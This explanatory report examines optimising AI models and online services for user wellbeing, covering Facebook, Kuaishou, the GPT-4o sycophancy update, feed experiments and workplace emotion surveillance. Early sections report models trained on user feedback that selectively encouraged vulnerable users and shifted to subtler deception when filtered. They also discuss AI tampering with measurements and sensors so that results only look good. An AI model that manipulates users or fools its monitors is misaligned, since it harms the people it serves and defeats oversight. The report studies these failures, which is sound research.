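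The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users easily swayed and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to use details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful encouragement to the easily swayed users and acted appropriately with nearly everyone else, because this earned the highest rating from each group. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

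Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead used a subtler tactic, talking users out of their trips by, for example, asking about the weather at the destination. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for concern about wellbeing would have found it even when the advice was harmful.

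The same pattern appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers call some of the feedback unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that AI models flattered more than the real people they talked with, and that simulated users flattered even more than the models, so simulated users may be too easy to please.

Evidence from real people points in the same direction but is weaker. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings led models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with an AI model. Conversations that might moderately or severely weaken a person's judgement or control got more positive ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, so the study cannot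 show whether the same people would have preferred a better reply. Companies do train on such ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the system usually has no information about them. Dense sensing would make people easier to exploit, because the readings that show how the student nurse feels would also help a system detect when she is lonely or tired and predict what she will agree to.

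### Changing the person or the report

A system trained on the nurse's wellbeing score can raise that score in three ways. It can improve her life, for example by ending the videos early enough for her to sleep. It can change what she reports, by asking how she feels just after a funny clip and never after a bad shift. Or it can change her, such as by persuading her to stop caring about the exam. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make results look good without achieving good results.

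Extra signals help most when the system changes only what she reports. If she rates her mood highly after the clip but sleeps badly that night, her watch data will conflict with her answer. Extra signals help less when the system changes her, because her answers, messages and pulse may then all agree. If she stops caring about the exam, for example, she may really be calmer. The same sensor readings could then indicate an improvement on a hedonic theory of wellbeing, but probably a loss on a theory based on what she would want if better informed.

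Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that even a very large set of sensors may not reveal whether things are going well. They imagine an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks the actions with the best-looking predictions. An action can look good because people are happy or because it tampers with the cameras. To predict the pictures correctly, the model may need to represent the tampering internally, even though no picture will show it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

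Developers could train the model on past cases in which people know the truth. In the nurse's case, a panel of experts might study all her data and label each week as good or bad. But the model could fit those labels equally well by reporting what its own picture of the world implies about her life or by predicting what the panel will conclude. These two rules give the same answer whenever the panel is right, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They differ when the panel is fooled, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

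With more sensors, the panel is fooled less often. But a model that has learned to predict the panel's conclusion can just as well predict what a panel with more sensors would conclude, and some forms of tampering might falsify every sensor's readings. Keeping a few sensors secret as a check may help, unless the model can infer that they exist. ARC, the research organisation that published the argument, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI model's picture of the world and a human's. ARC looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, so it rejects any method that could fail. The argument does not show that such a failure is likely for a given system.

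Sensors that can be fooled may still work if fooling them takes more effort than improving the person's life. Suppose that raising every signal by one point through a real improvement takes 20 units of effort, while faking a point on one signal takes 3. With six signals, faking them all takes less effort, at 18 units. With seven it takes 21, so improving her life becomes the easier option. This assumes, as in the insurer's case, that no single trick raises every signal. *some hacky elk ideas*, an online post about the problem, makes a similar point that data held back as a check helps most when faking it requires separate work. If a more capable AI system could fake each signal with 1 unit of effort, and improving her life were no easier than before, the service would need 21 signals.

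Choosing checks at random makes faking them even harder. For example, the service might have 40 ways to check on the nurse, such as calling her next month or asking a friend she has named, and pick one at random only after the system has acted. If the system had faked ten of these checks, there would still be a 75 per cent chance of the service picking one it had not faked.

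## What happened when online services optimised for satisfaction and wellbeing

Experiments on AI training can isolate the effect of one signal, but most of them use models in place of people. Several companies have tried something similar on millions of real users, changing what their services optimise in the hope of satisfying people better or doing them more good. The evidence on the effects is patchy, because it comes from company announcements, leaked documents, court testimony and a few experiments by outsiders.

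### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook published a summary of research on whether social media is good for people. The research suggested that scrolling passively through other people's posts can make users feel worse, partly through envy, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can be good for them. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded by telling product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the News Feed would prioritise posts that people were likely to discuss with their friends.

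A panel of thousands of users told Facebook which content they found most meaningful. But Facebook could not ask everyone about every post, so its ranking relied on points for different kinds of interaction. According to reporting quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved.

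Suppose the student nurse posts a photo from the last day of her exams, and a cousin posts an insult about people in the next town. A friend of both has a 40 per cent chance of liking the photo and a 5 per cent chance of writing a long, furious comment under the insult. If the ranking gives one point for a like and 30 for a long comment, the photo's expected score is 0.4 and the insult's is 1.5, so the friend sees the insult first.

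Something like this seems to have happened to publishers. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained to Facebook about the success of a post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding readers. Peretti wasn't a neutral source, because BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook traffic. Nieman Lab (2021) describes an outside report from 2019 which found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained from the change, and that the "angry" emoji dominated many pages. A comparison over time can't separate the effect of the new ranking from that of other events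 in American politics in those months, but both accounts fit what one would expect from the points.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report on leaked documents, describes Facebook employees who found that the algorithm was making harms worse and proposed changes, which managers sometimes overruled. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that posts' scores had no upper limit, although the average post scored a few hundred. Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by demoting them, but a demotion that halves a post's score will bury a post with 300 points and may leave one with a million at the top of the feed. Capping each signal would have helped, as it does against heavy-tailed errors in reward models.

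The score was three steps away from wellbeing. The research linked active use to wellbeing, the panel said which interactions were meaningful, and the points counted the kinds of interaction a computer can recognise. The research was partly about people who had chosen to talk to their friends, so it was weak evidence about what would happen if Facebook nudged everyone to comment more. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. At the last step, the points missed much of what made an interaction meaningful, because an angry comment could earn as many as a kind one. Also counting reshares, replies and emojis could not correct this, because an argument produces all of them.

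Wellbeing may also not have been the main reason for the change. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal documents from late 2017 that charted a decline in commenting, liking and resharing, which Facebook wanted to reverse quickly. The new metric rewarded those activities. However, Facebook told investors that a related change to its video product had reduced time spent on the service by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. A company that cared only about short-term engagement would not have kept that change. Partnership on AI found no public account of whether either change made anyone feel better.

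### Ranking every video from a few survey answers

Between 2012 and 2016, while YouTube was working towards a billion hours of viewing a day, it also penalised clickbait and added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking. Partnership on AI notes that the company has not said exactly what these measures are. The clickbait penalty reduced viewing at first, but John Doerr, an early investor in Google, reports in a book that viewing recovered within months as people looked for more satisfying videos.

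Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have published much more detail in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Their app sometimes shows a one-tap question under a video, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which users can answer with yes, no or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

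The engineers attach a small network to the main ranking network and train the small one only on these answers, because clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers if all the data were mixed together. The small network learns to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. Each network can use what the other has learned but cannot overwrite it. A further step trains the main network to leave a wider gap between the scores of satisfying and unsatisfying videos than the small network does. The app ranks videos by the main network's scores, so one person's answer slightly changes the scores of many videos that nobody was asked about.

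Kuaishou tested this for a week on about 5 per cent of its main traffic, in two parts of its service. The table shows some of the changes compared with the existing ranking.

| Measure | First part of the service | Second part of the service |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Comments | +0.18% | +0.98% |
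| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Users' activity over seven days | +0.04% | +0.04% |

So a few survey answers can improve a ranking that already uses huge amounts of behavioural data, without reducing viewing time. But the ranking was both optimised for survey answers and judged by them, so the gain does not show that people were better off. Asking the same users a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent might have provided an independent check.

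The question is also narrow. The nurse might be satisfied with each of thirty clips and still regret the evening when her alarm goes off, and a ranking that increases watch time could make such evenings more common. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who dislike a clip enough to leave within a few seconds never see it. Kuaishou's engineers support their survey by showing that people who answer "dissatisfied" also watch and like the video less. This is evidence that people don't tap at random, but if their answers always agreed with their behaviour, the survey couldn't correct the behavioural data.

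Developers who set out to optimise satisfaction can easily slip back into measuring engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data, which its developers tested for a week on top of the Kuaishou system. They report gains on a "comprehensive set of user satisfaction metrics", but none of the metrics they list involves asking users whether they were satisfied. The metrics are retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments.

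### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

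A small example shows how an informative signal can do this. Suppose the nurse tells ChatGPT that she plans to skip her exam. The primary signal gives 0.8 points to a reply that questions the plan and 0.6 to one that praises it, while a signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, training favours the reply that questions the plan. If the ratings signal is added with more than half the weight of the primary signal, training favours the praise, even though the primary signal still scores both replies as before.

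This is the clearest case of an added signal making a deployed service worse overall, though OpenAI's account does not quite prove it. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI initially assessed that several of them may have contributed to the problem together. It did not report training a version with everything except the thumbs ratings, which would have shown whether the ratings were responsible. The account is still consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to tell people what they wanted to hear.

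Having more signals did not help OpenAI catch the problem before release either. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Users would be expected to like a model trained partly on their approval, so the comparison provided little independent evidence. The most useful warning came from a few expert testers, whose judgement was not part of the reward and who said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

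In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since committed to including tests for flattery in its release process, letting some users try new models early and give direct feedback, and blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good. By the time of the update, OpenAI had published methods for studying ChatGPT's emotional effects and run a randomised trial of them with the MIT Media Lab, but it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the process for approving a release.

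### Outside tests of different feeds

Companies choose which of their results to publish, so independent studies are especially valuable. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

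The tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed much more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They made readers angrier (by 0.27) but also slightly happier (by 0.12), so judged by happiness alone, they would have seemed an improvement. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political choices 0.18 lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service, so people's use of the service conflicted with their stated wishes, at least about politics.

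Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry than the ones Twitter chose and made readers happier, partly because the list left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents remained about as common. A reader who wants to hear less from opponents may be more comfortable with such a feed, but her life may not be going better on an objective-list theory that values understanding.

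Nobody used this third feed. The researchers assembled it afterwards from about twenty tweets per person, using each person's survey answers to select the tweets. The same people also reported how the tweets made them feel. Someone in a generous mood might say both that she wanted a tweet and that it made her happy, which would make the ranking look better than it was.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, which changed people's feeds for months during and after the 2024 US presidential election. They gave 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds, and randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible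 sources.

After up to about four months of altered feeds, hostility between supporters of the two parties had fallen by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, measured with a standard five-item questionnaire on whether people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, covering meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting or harmful content, worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the feed that added news and from one that showed political views people would not expect from each party.

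The study could detect very small changes in other survey measures, so it probably would have detected a large average effect on wellbeing. But it did not test ranking by wellbeing. Most of the feeds aimed to reduce political hostility, and none learned from people's reports of how they felt. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The results show that a feed can achieve its designers' aim while slightly worsening something they were not trying to change. Stray and colleagues could see this only because they had decided in advance to measure other outcomes too.

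The new feeds reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.20, but increased active use of X by 0.32. So a more civil feed does not always reduce active use, although a change in ranking that helps one service's business may hurt another's.

Other recent experiments have mostly looked at politics. Stray and colleagues describe two on X. In a 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues, demoting hostile posts for ten days reduced hostility between parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues switched people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in such hostility. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access, which makes such experiments harder to do. Browser extensions work without a platform's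 cooperation but are expensive to build, and mock platforms lack the variety of real feeds.

### Did companies lack the data or the incentive?

The case for dense sensing assumes that companies optimise for clicks because they cannot measure wellbeing well enough. A competing explanation is that they often know enough about the harm they do but earn too little from preventing it. In that case, a better sensor would give them more information, which they could ignore or use to hold people's attention.

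Litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides the best evidence for the rival view. A coalition of US states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children and hidden what it knew about the risks. The trial began in California on 18 August 2026. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), former employee Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company publicly acknowledged. The states also questioned Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app, and accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it.

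If Béjar is right, Meta knew from its own surveys that something was wrong, and did not need pulse readings to find out. But Meta denies the allegations, and the case settled in its second week, so no court decided whether the states' account was true. Lawyers for the states also chose which documents and witnesses to present first. In *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses Meta of choosing profit over children's wellbeing, but Oregon was a party to the lawsuit.

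Facebook's treatment of emoji reactions is a smaller example and also fits the rival view only in part. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that employees proposed reducing the weight of emojis in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it cut the weight to one and a half times that of a like. One employee attributed the earlier decision to caution about treating some emotions differently from others. That concern is about values, and Facebook would have faced it even if it could measure every user's anger perfectly.

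Other cases look more like failures of measurement. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it withdrew the model within days of seeing the effects. Facebook accepted a 5 per cent fall in time spent because it believed that people would benefit. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate, since a company decides which measurements to pay for. Kuaishou, for example, asks people whether they are satisfied with a video, and their answers improve its ranking and increase viewing, but it has less commercial reason to ask about their sleep.

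The terms of the Meta settlement, which a judge approved on 26 August, address incentives more directly than measurement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also stop showing them like counts, silence notifications during school hours and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Most of these are fixed rules rather than scores to maximise. Like the floors in the four-attribute example, the night-time block protects something, in this case sleep, without requiring anyone to measure it.

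The states value the settlement at up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion. The states' figure averages $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 3 per cent of Meta's annual profit if every quarter matches the latest, for which NPR reports a profit of $16 billion. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will still earn nearly all of its money by selling attention to advertisers. The agreement does address competition between apps. Meta (2026) says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so about 30 per cent of its payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching amounts. The daily limit also falls to one hour if other companies join. Even a company that measured its users' wellbeing well could lose them to rivals if it alone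 stopped pursuing attention.

Meta must also pay for an independent auditor to check every year for five years whether it is keeping to the terms, and for a new research foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing using data from users who consent. Those users may differ from the ones who don't consent. A larger problem is that if teenagers sleep better in 2028, the cause might be the night-time block, the silenced notifications, the hidden likes, or something outside the apps, such as a school phone ban. To find out which change helped, Meta would have to introduce them at different times for randomly chosen groups, which the published terms do not require.

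## What continuous sensing costs in privacy, stress and power

Some employers already use software that estimates how their workers feel. For The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, the journalist Ellen Cushing tried the program MorphCast during a meeting with her boss. It classified her facial expressions as mostly amused, determined and interested, and occasionally impatient. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* lists other examples from her article. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices, and the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs that can measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Schools in Hong Kong have used the program 4 Little Trees to read pupils' expressions through their webcams.

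Burger King announced in 2026 that it would put an AI chatbot called Patty in its workers' headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty detects when cashiers fail to say please and thank you, and warns when a soda fountain is running low. Patty measures politeness rather than wellbeing, but a headset that picks up every word could also supply data to a wellbeing model.

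In December 2025, Meta filed a patent application for a wearable that would record its wearer's voice and surroundings all day, according to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions, Watches You Take Your* (July 2026). An AI model would transcribe the wearer's speech and infer emotions from the words and from sounds such as sighs and laughter. The device would also log nearby objects and when the wearer takes medication (Toohey, 2026, *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*). Its stated purpose is to recommend workouts that suit the wearer's mood.

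Most patents never become products. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company often files patents for ideas that "may or may not be implemented". Amazon did sell something similar. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's Halo fitness band, launched in 2020, had a microphone that analysed the wearer's tone of voice. After a public backlash, the company left the microphone out of the next model, and in 2023 it dropped the whole product line.

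### What monitoring does to workers

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly to find out whether it makes people work harder. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers and experimental volunteers. The table shows the average correlations with monitoring. Counterproductive behaviour includes slacking and wasting the employer's resources.

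| Outcome | Samples | People (approximate) | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,300 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,200 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,500 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,800 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its workers and the correlation with stress was 0.11, a random monitored worker would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56 times in 100. This average also comes from studies with widely varying results. Judging by their spread, the true correlation with stress could be from about −0.25 to 0.47 in most settings, so monitoring may be associated with less stress in some workplaces.

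It is less clear whether monitoring causes the stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in real workplaces but zero in laboratory studies. The laboratory studies may miss the harm, because a volunteer who puts pegs in a box for five minutes has little to fear from being monitored. But nearly all the workplace studies compared existing groups or relied on workers' own reports of being monitored, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that are stressful anyway, such as call-centre work.

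Monitoring was most strongly related to stress in studies where the system gave workers feedback (0.27, compared with −0.02 where it did not). Those studies may differ in other ways, but the result is a concern for dense sensing, because an app meant to help people feel better will usually tell them how they are doing. Advocates could reply that workers would welcome feedback meant for their own benefit. Siegel and colleagues planned to test whether monitoring in employees' interests reduces satisfaction and raises stress by less, but found too few studies.

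A larger meta-analysis by Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022), covering 94 samples and 23,461 workers, also found more stress under monitoring and no evidence of better performance. It probably includes many of the same studies, so it is only partly independent. The way employers monitor workers seems to make some difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of that work, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* describes a strong link between non-stop tracking and poor mental health, and recommends prohibiting such tracking.

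### Acting for the monitor and keeping quiet

Most of this research concerns calls, keystrokes and output, and half of the studies Siegel and colleagues found date from 2009 or earlier. The evidence on emotion-reading systems comes mainly from surveys and interviews. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 70 per cent of respondents opposed emotion recognition at work. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, who regarded the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The interviews also suggested that such systems push workers to display the feelings their employer expects, and that some would fake those feelings to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate how many workers would respond this way.

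Andalibi's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, in The Conversation, describes a participant with several health conditions who expected that knowing about the emotion tracking would itself harm her mental health. Another participant, with a diagnosed mental health condition, feared that their employer would decide they were "no longer a good fit". A wellbeing system could therefore lower the wellbeing of the people it is supposed to help, who would also have the strongest reason to hide their distress from it.

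Hiding how you feel takes effort, even if the software is easy to fool. According to The Irish Times, a prototype mood tracker for the office company WeWork gave high scores for uncomfortable smiles. Cushing worries more about software that works, because employees would then have a second job, "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Suppose an employer requires a cheerfulness score of 8, and the effort of faking rises with the square of the change, as in the Nairobi model. A worker who naturally scores 5 must fake 3 points, while one who naturally scores 2 must fake 6, which takes four times as much effort. Faking is therefore hardest for the workers who feel worst, and a sensor that is harder to fool increases the effort they need.

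People may also avoid saying or looking up things because someone might be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known studies compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that views fell suddenly by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found a fall of a few per cent for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Other news from the same period may explain part of the change in both studies.

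People fear a police file more than a wellbeing score, so these figures may not apply to wellbeing sensing. But even a small chilling effect would make dense sensing less accurate, because people's own words have given the best estimates of how they feel. If the student nurse stops telling her friends in messages that she is miserable, she loses their sympathy, and the model no longer has its best evidence of how she feels.

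### Who holds the data

Researchers at Northeastern University and several other institutions tested nine widely used workplace monitoring platforms by signing up as an employer, then logging in as an employee and recording what each platform sent to other companies. All nine shared workers' names, email addresses and employers with third parties, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. They also sent information about workers' online activity, such as the pages they visited, to a total of 145 outside domains. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location at any time, possibly even after the worker clocks out.

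These platforms mostly handle working hours and tasks. If a wellbeing platform shared data in the same way, outsiders could learn who was depressed. Together, the readings would show in real time where people were distressed. A health ministry could use them to send counsellors to a town where a factory had just closed. But an advertiser could use them to find people who are lonely at midnight, and a government could use them to find which districts are angry enough to protest.

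Employers have a financial reason to want continuous sensing of their workers' wellbeing. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by a coalition of research and labour organisations that warns of secret tracking of workers' emotions. The report, based partly on the experiences of 25 California workers, also discusses "surveillance wages", where an employer uses predictions to find the lowest pay a worker would accept. A worker who is exhausted and frightened of losing her job will probably accept less than one who is doing well, so an employer who could measure her distress accurately could offer her less. The coalition campaigns for tighter regulation, and 25 accounts can't show how common such practices are.

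Whoever collects data on people's moods may also control things that affect those moods. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* describes an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether their emotions changed. The effects were tiny. Facebook could run the experiment without asking users because it controlled both the feed and the measurement.

Managers have this power even when the sensing is inaccurate, because they can act on a wrong score as easily as on a right one. A 2022 New York Times investigation, cited by The Decoder, found that the health company UnitedHealth had marked social workers down for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In a 2018 study of photographs of basketball players, Lauren Rhue found that emotion-recognition software rated Black players as angrier than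 their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. After the ban, MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, both the ban and its exceptions are narrow. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, so it doesn't apply to software that judges mood from the content of written messages. But the safety exception does not cover general monitoring of stress, so an employer may not use a camera to look for burnout, even to help employees.

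Data protection law only partly covers data about emotions. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* explains that EU law does not treat all such data as personal data, and that even when it does, the data may fall outside the special categories that have the strongest protection.

The EU's AI Act classes police emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so police may use them if they meet certain obligations. The European Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban, citing doubts about the science and the risk of bias. The legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar considers the final law inadequate. He argues that AI might detect emotions that no human observer can see and that the person has not yet noticed, so she can neither hide them nor choose to disclose them. He thinks classing such inferences as sensitive data would not be enough,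 because the law lets authorities process sensitive data for reasons such as the public interest. He therefore wants an absolute ban on police use, a rule against admitting such inferences as evidence, and a new human right to "opacity", which would bar the state from accessing people's invisible and unconscious emotions for any reason.

The case for an absolute right is strong because exceptions tend to grow, and because people can't correct a claim about feelings they don't know they have. But its boundary would be hard to draw, because a police officer may hear a voice tremble, and a microphone may pick up the same tremor when it is too slight to hear. The right would also bind only the state, so it would not stop an employer or an advertiser from building the same map. It would still let a health ministry ask people how they feel, since they can decide what to reveal when they answer.

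The United States has no equivalent federal ban, but California passed one for workplaces on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. It protects only employees, while the EU's ban also covers pupils. It is wider than the EU's ban in the tools it covers, which include those that collect communications, so it probably applies to software that reads workers' messages for mood.

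The law also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but doesn't define the phrase. *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain*, an article by lawyers in The National Law Review, suggests that this may permit tools for detecting driver fatigue, doctor burnout or employee distress. If courts agree, an employer could present a general wellbeing monitor as a safety measure, which the EU guidelines rule out. Another exception covers some aviation and defence work where federal law or a federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

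Employers who break the law face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not define a violation. If an employer with 1,000 workers scanned their faces for a year, that could count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $500, or as one violation per worker, with a maximum of $500,000. If each worker's fortnightly pay period counted separately, the maximum could reach $13 million. Other states have narrower rules. According to HRKatha, Illinois limits AI analysis of video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition.

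### How many people need sensing?

A government that wants to know how its population is doing doesn't need to sense everyone. If it picks n people at random and asks each one how she is, the margin of error for the average, at 95 per cent confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation / √n.

For a margin of 0.05 standard deviations, n must be (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 people. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that margin is a tenth of a point. A country of 5 million needs practically the same number of people as one of 300 million, because population size hardly affects the error of a small random sample.

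Evaluating a policy takes more people. To estimate the difference between two groups to within the same margin, a trial needs about 3,070 people in each, or roughly 6,150 in all. A government that wanted separate averages for 50 regions would need 77,000 people. Both samples are far smaller than a national population, and most participants would need to answer only a few questions.

The formula assumes that everyone chosen responds. Suppose one person in ten is struggling, with a score two standard deviations below everyone else's, and that these people are half as likely to answer. They will make up only about 5 per cent of the answers, and the average will be too high by 0.095 standard deviations, nearly twice the margin of error. A larger sample does not reduce this error, and sensing the whole population does not remove it if people who are struggling also stop wearing their watches,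 as some evidence suggests. Money would be better spent on reaching the people who did not answer than on a million extra watches.

A government can describe wellbeing and evaluate policies with samples. Only a system that steers people according to their current state needs to sense everyone it steers. A service that ranks videos can learn a lot from a sample, as Kuaishou did from its few survey answers. It needs the nurse's own readings only to show her different videos because she is sad tonight.

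### Can technology or consent protect people?

Engineers can collect or reveal less data in several ways. One is to process the data on a nurse's own phone, so that recordings of her voice never leave it. This protects her from anyone who might steal or demand the recordings, but it does little if the phone then sends her employer a score, since the score is what the employer wants. It can also fail less obviously when an app on the phone shows her calm clips only on bad evenings. If the company can see which clips she watches, it can work out which evenings were bad.

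Another method is to publish only averages. Suppose a team of five has an average wellbeing score of 6. The nurse goes on leave, and the average of the other four is 6.75. If their scores haven't changed, a manager can subtract their total of 27 from the earlier total of 30 and learn that her score was 3. Larger groups make this subtraction less reliable, because other people's scores also change, but they don't rule it out.

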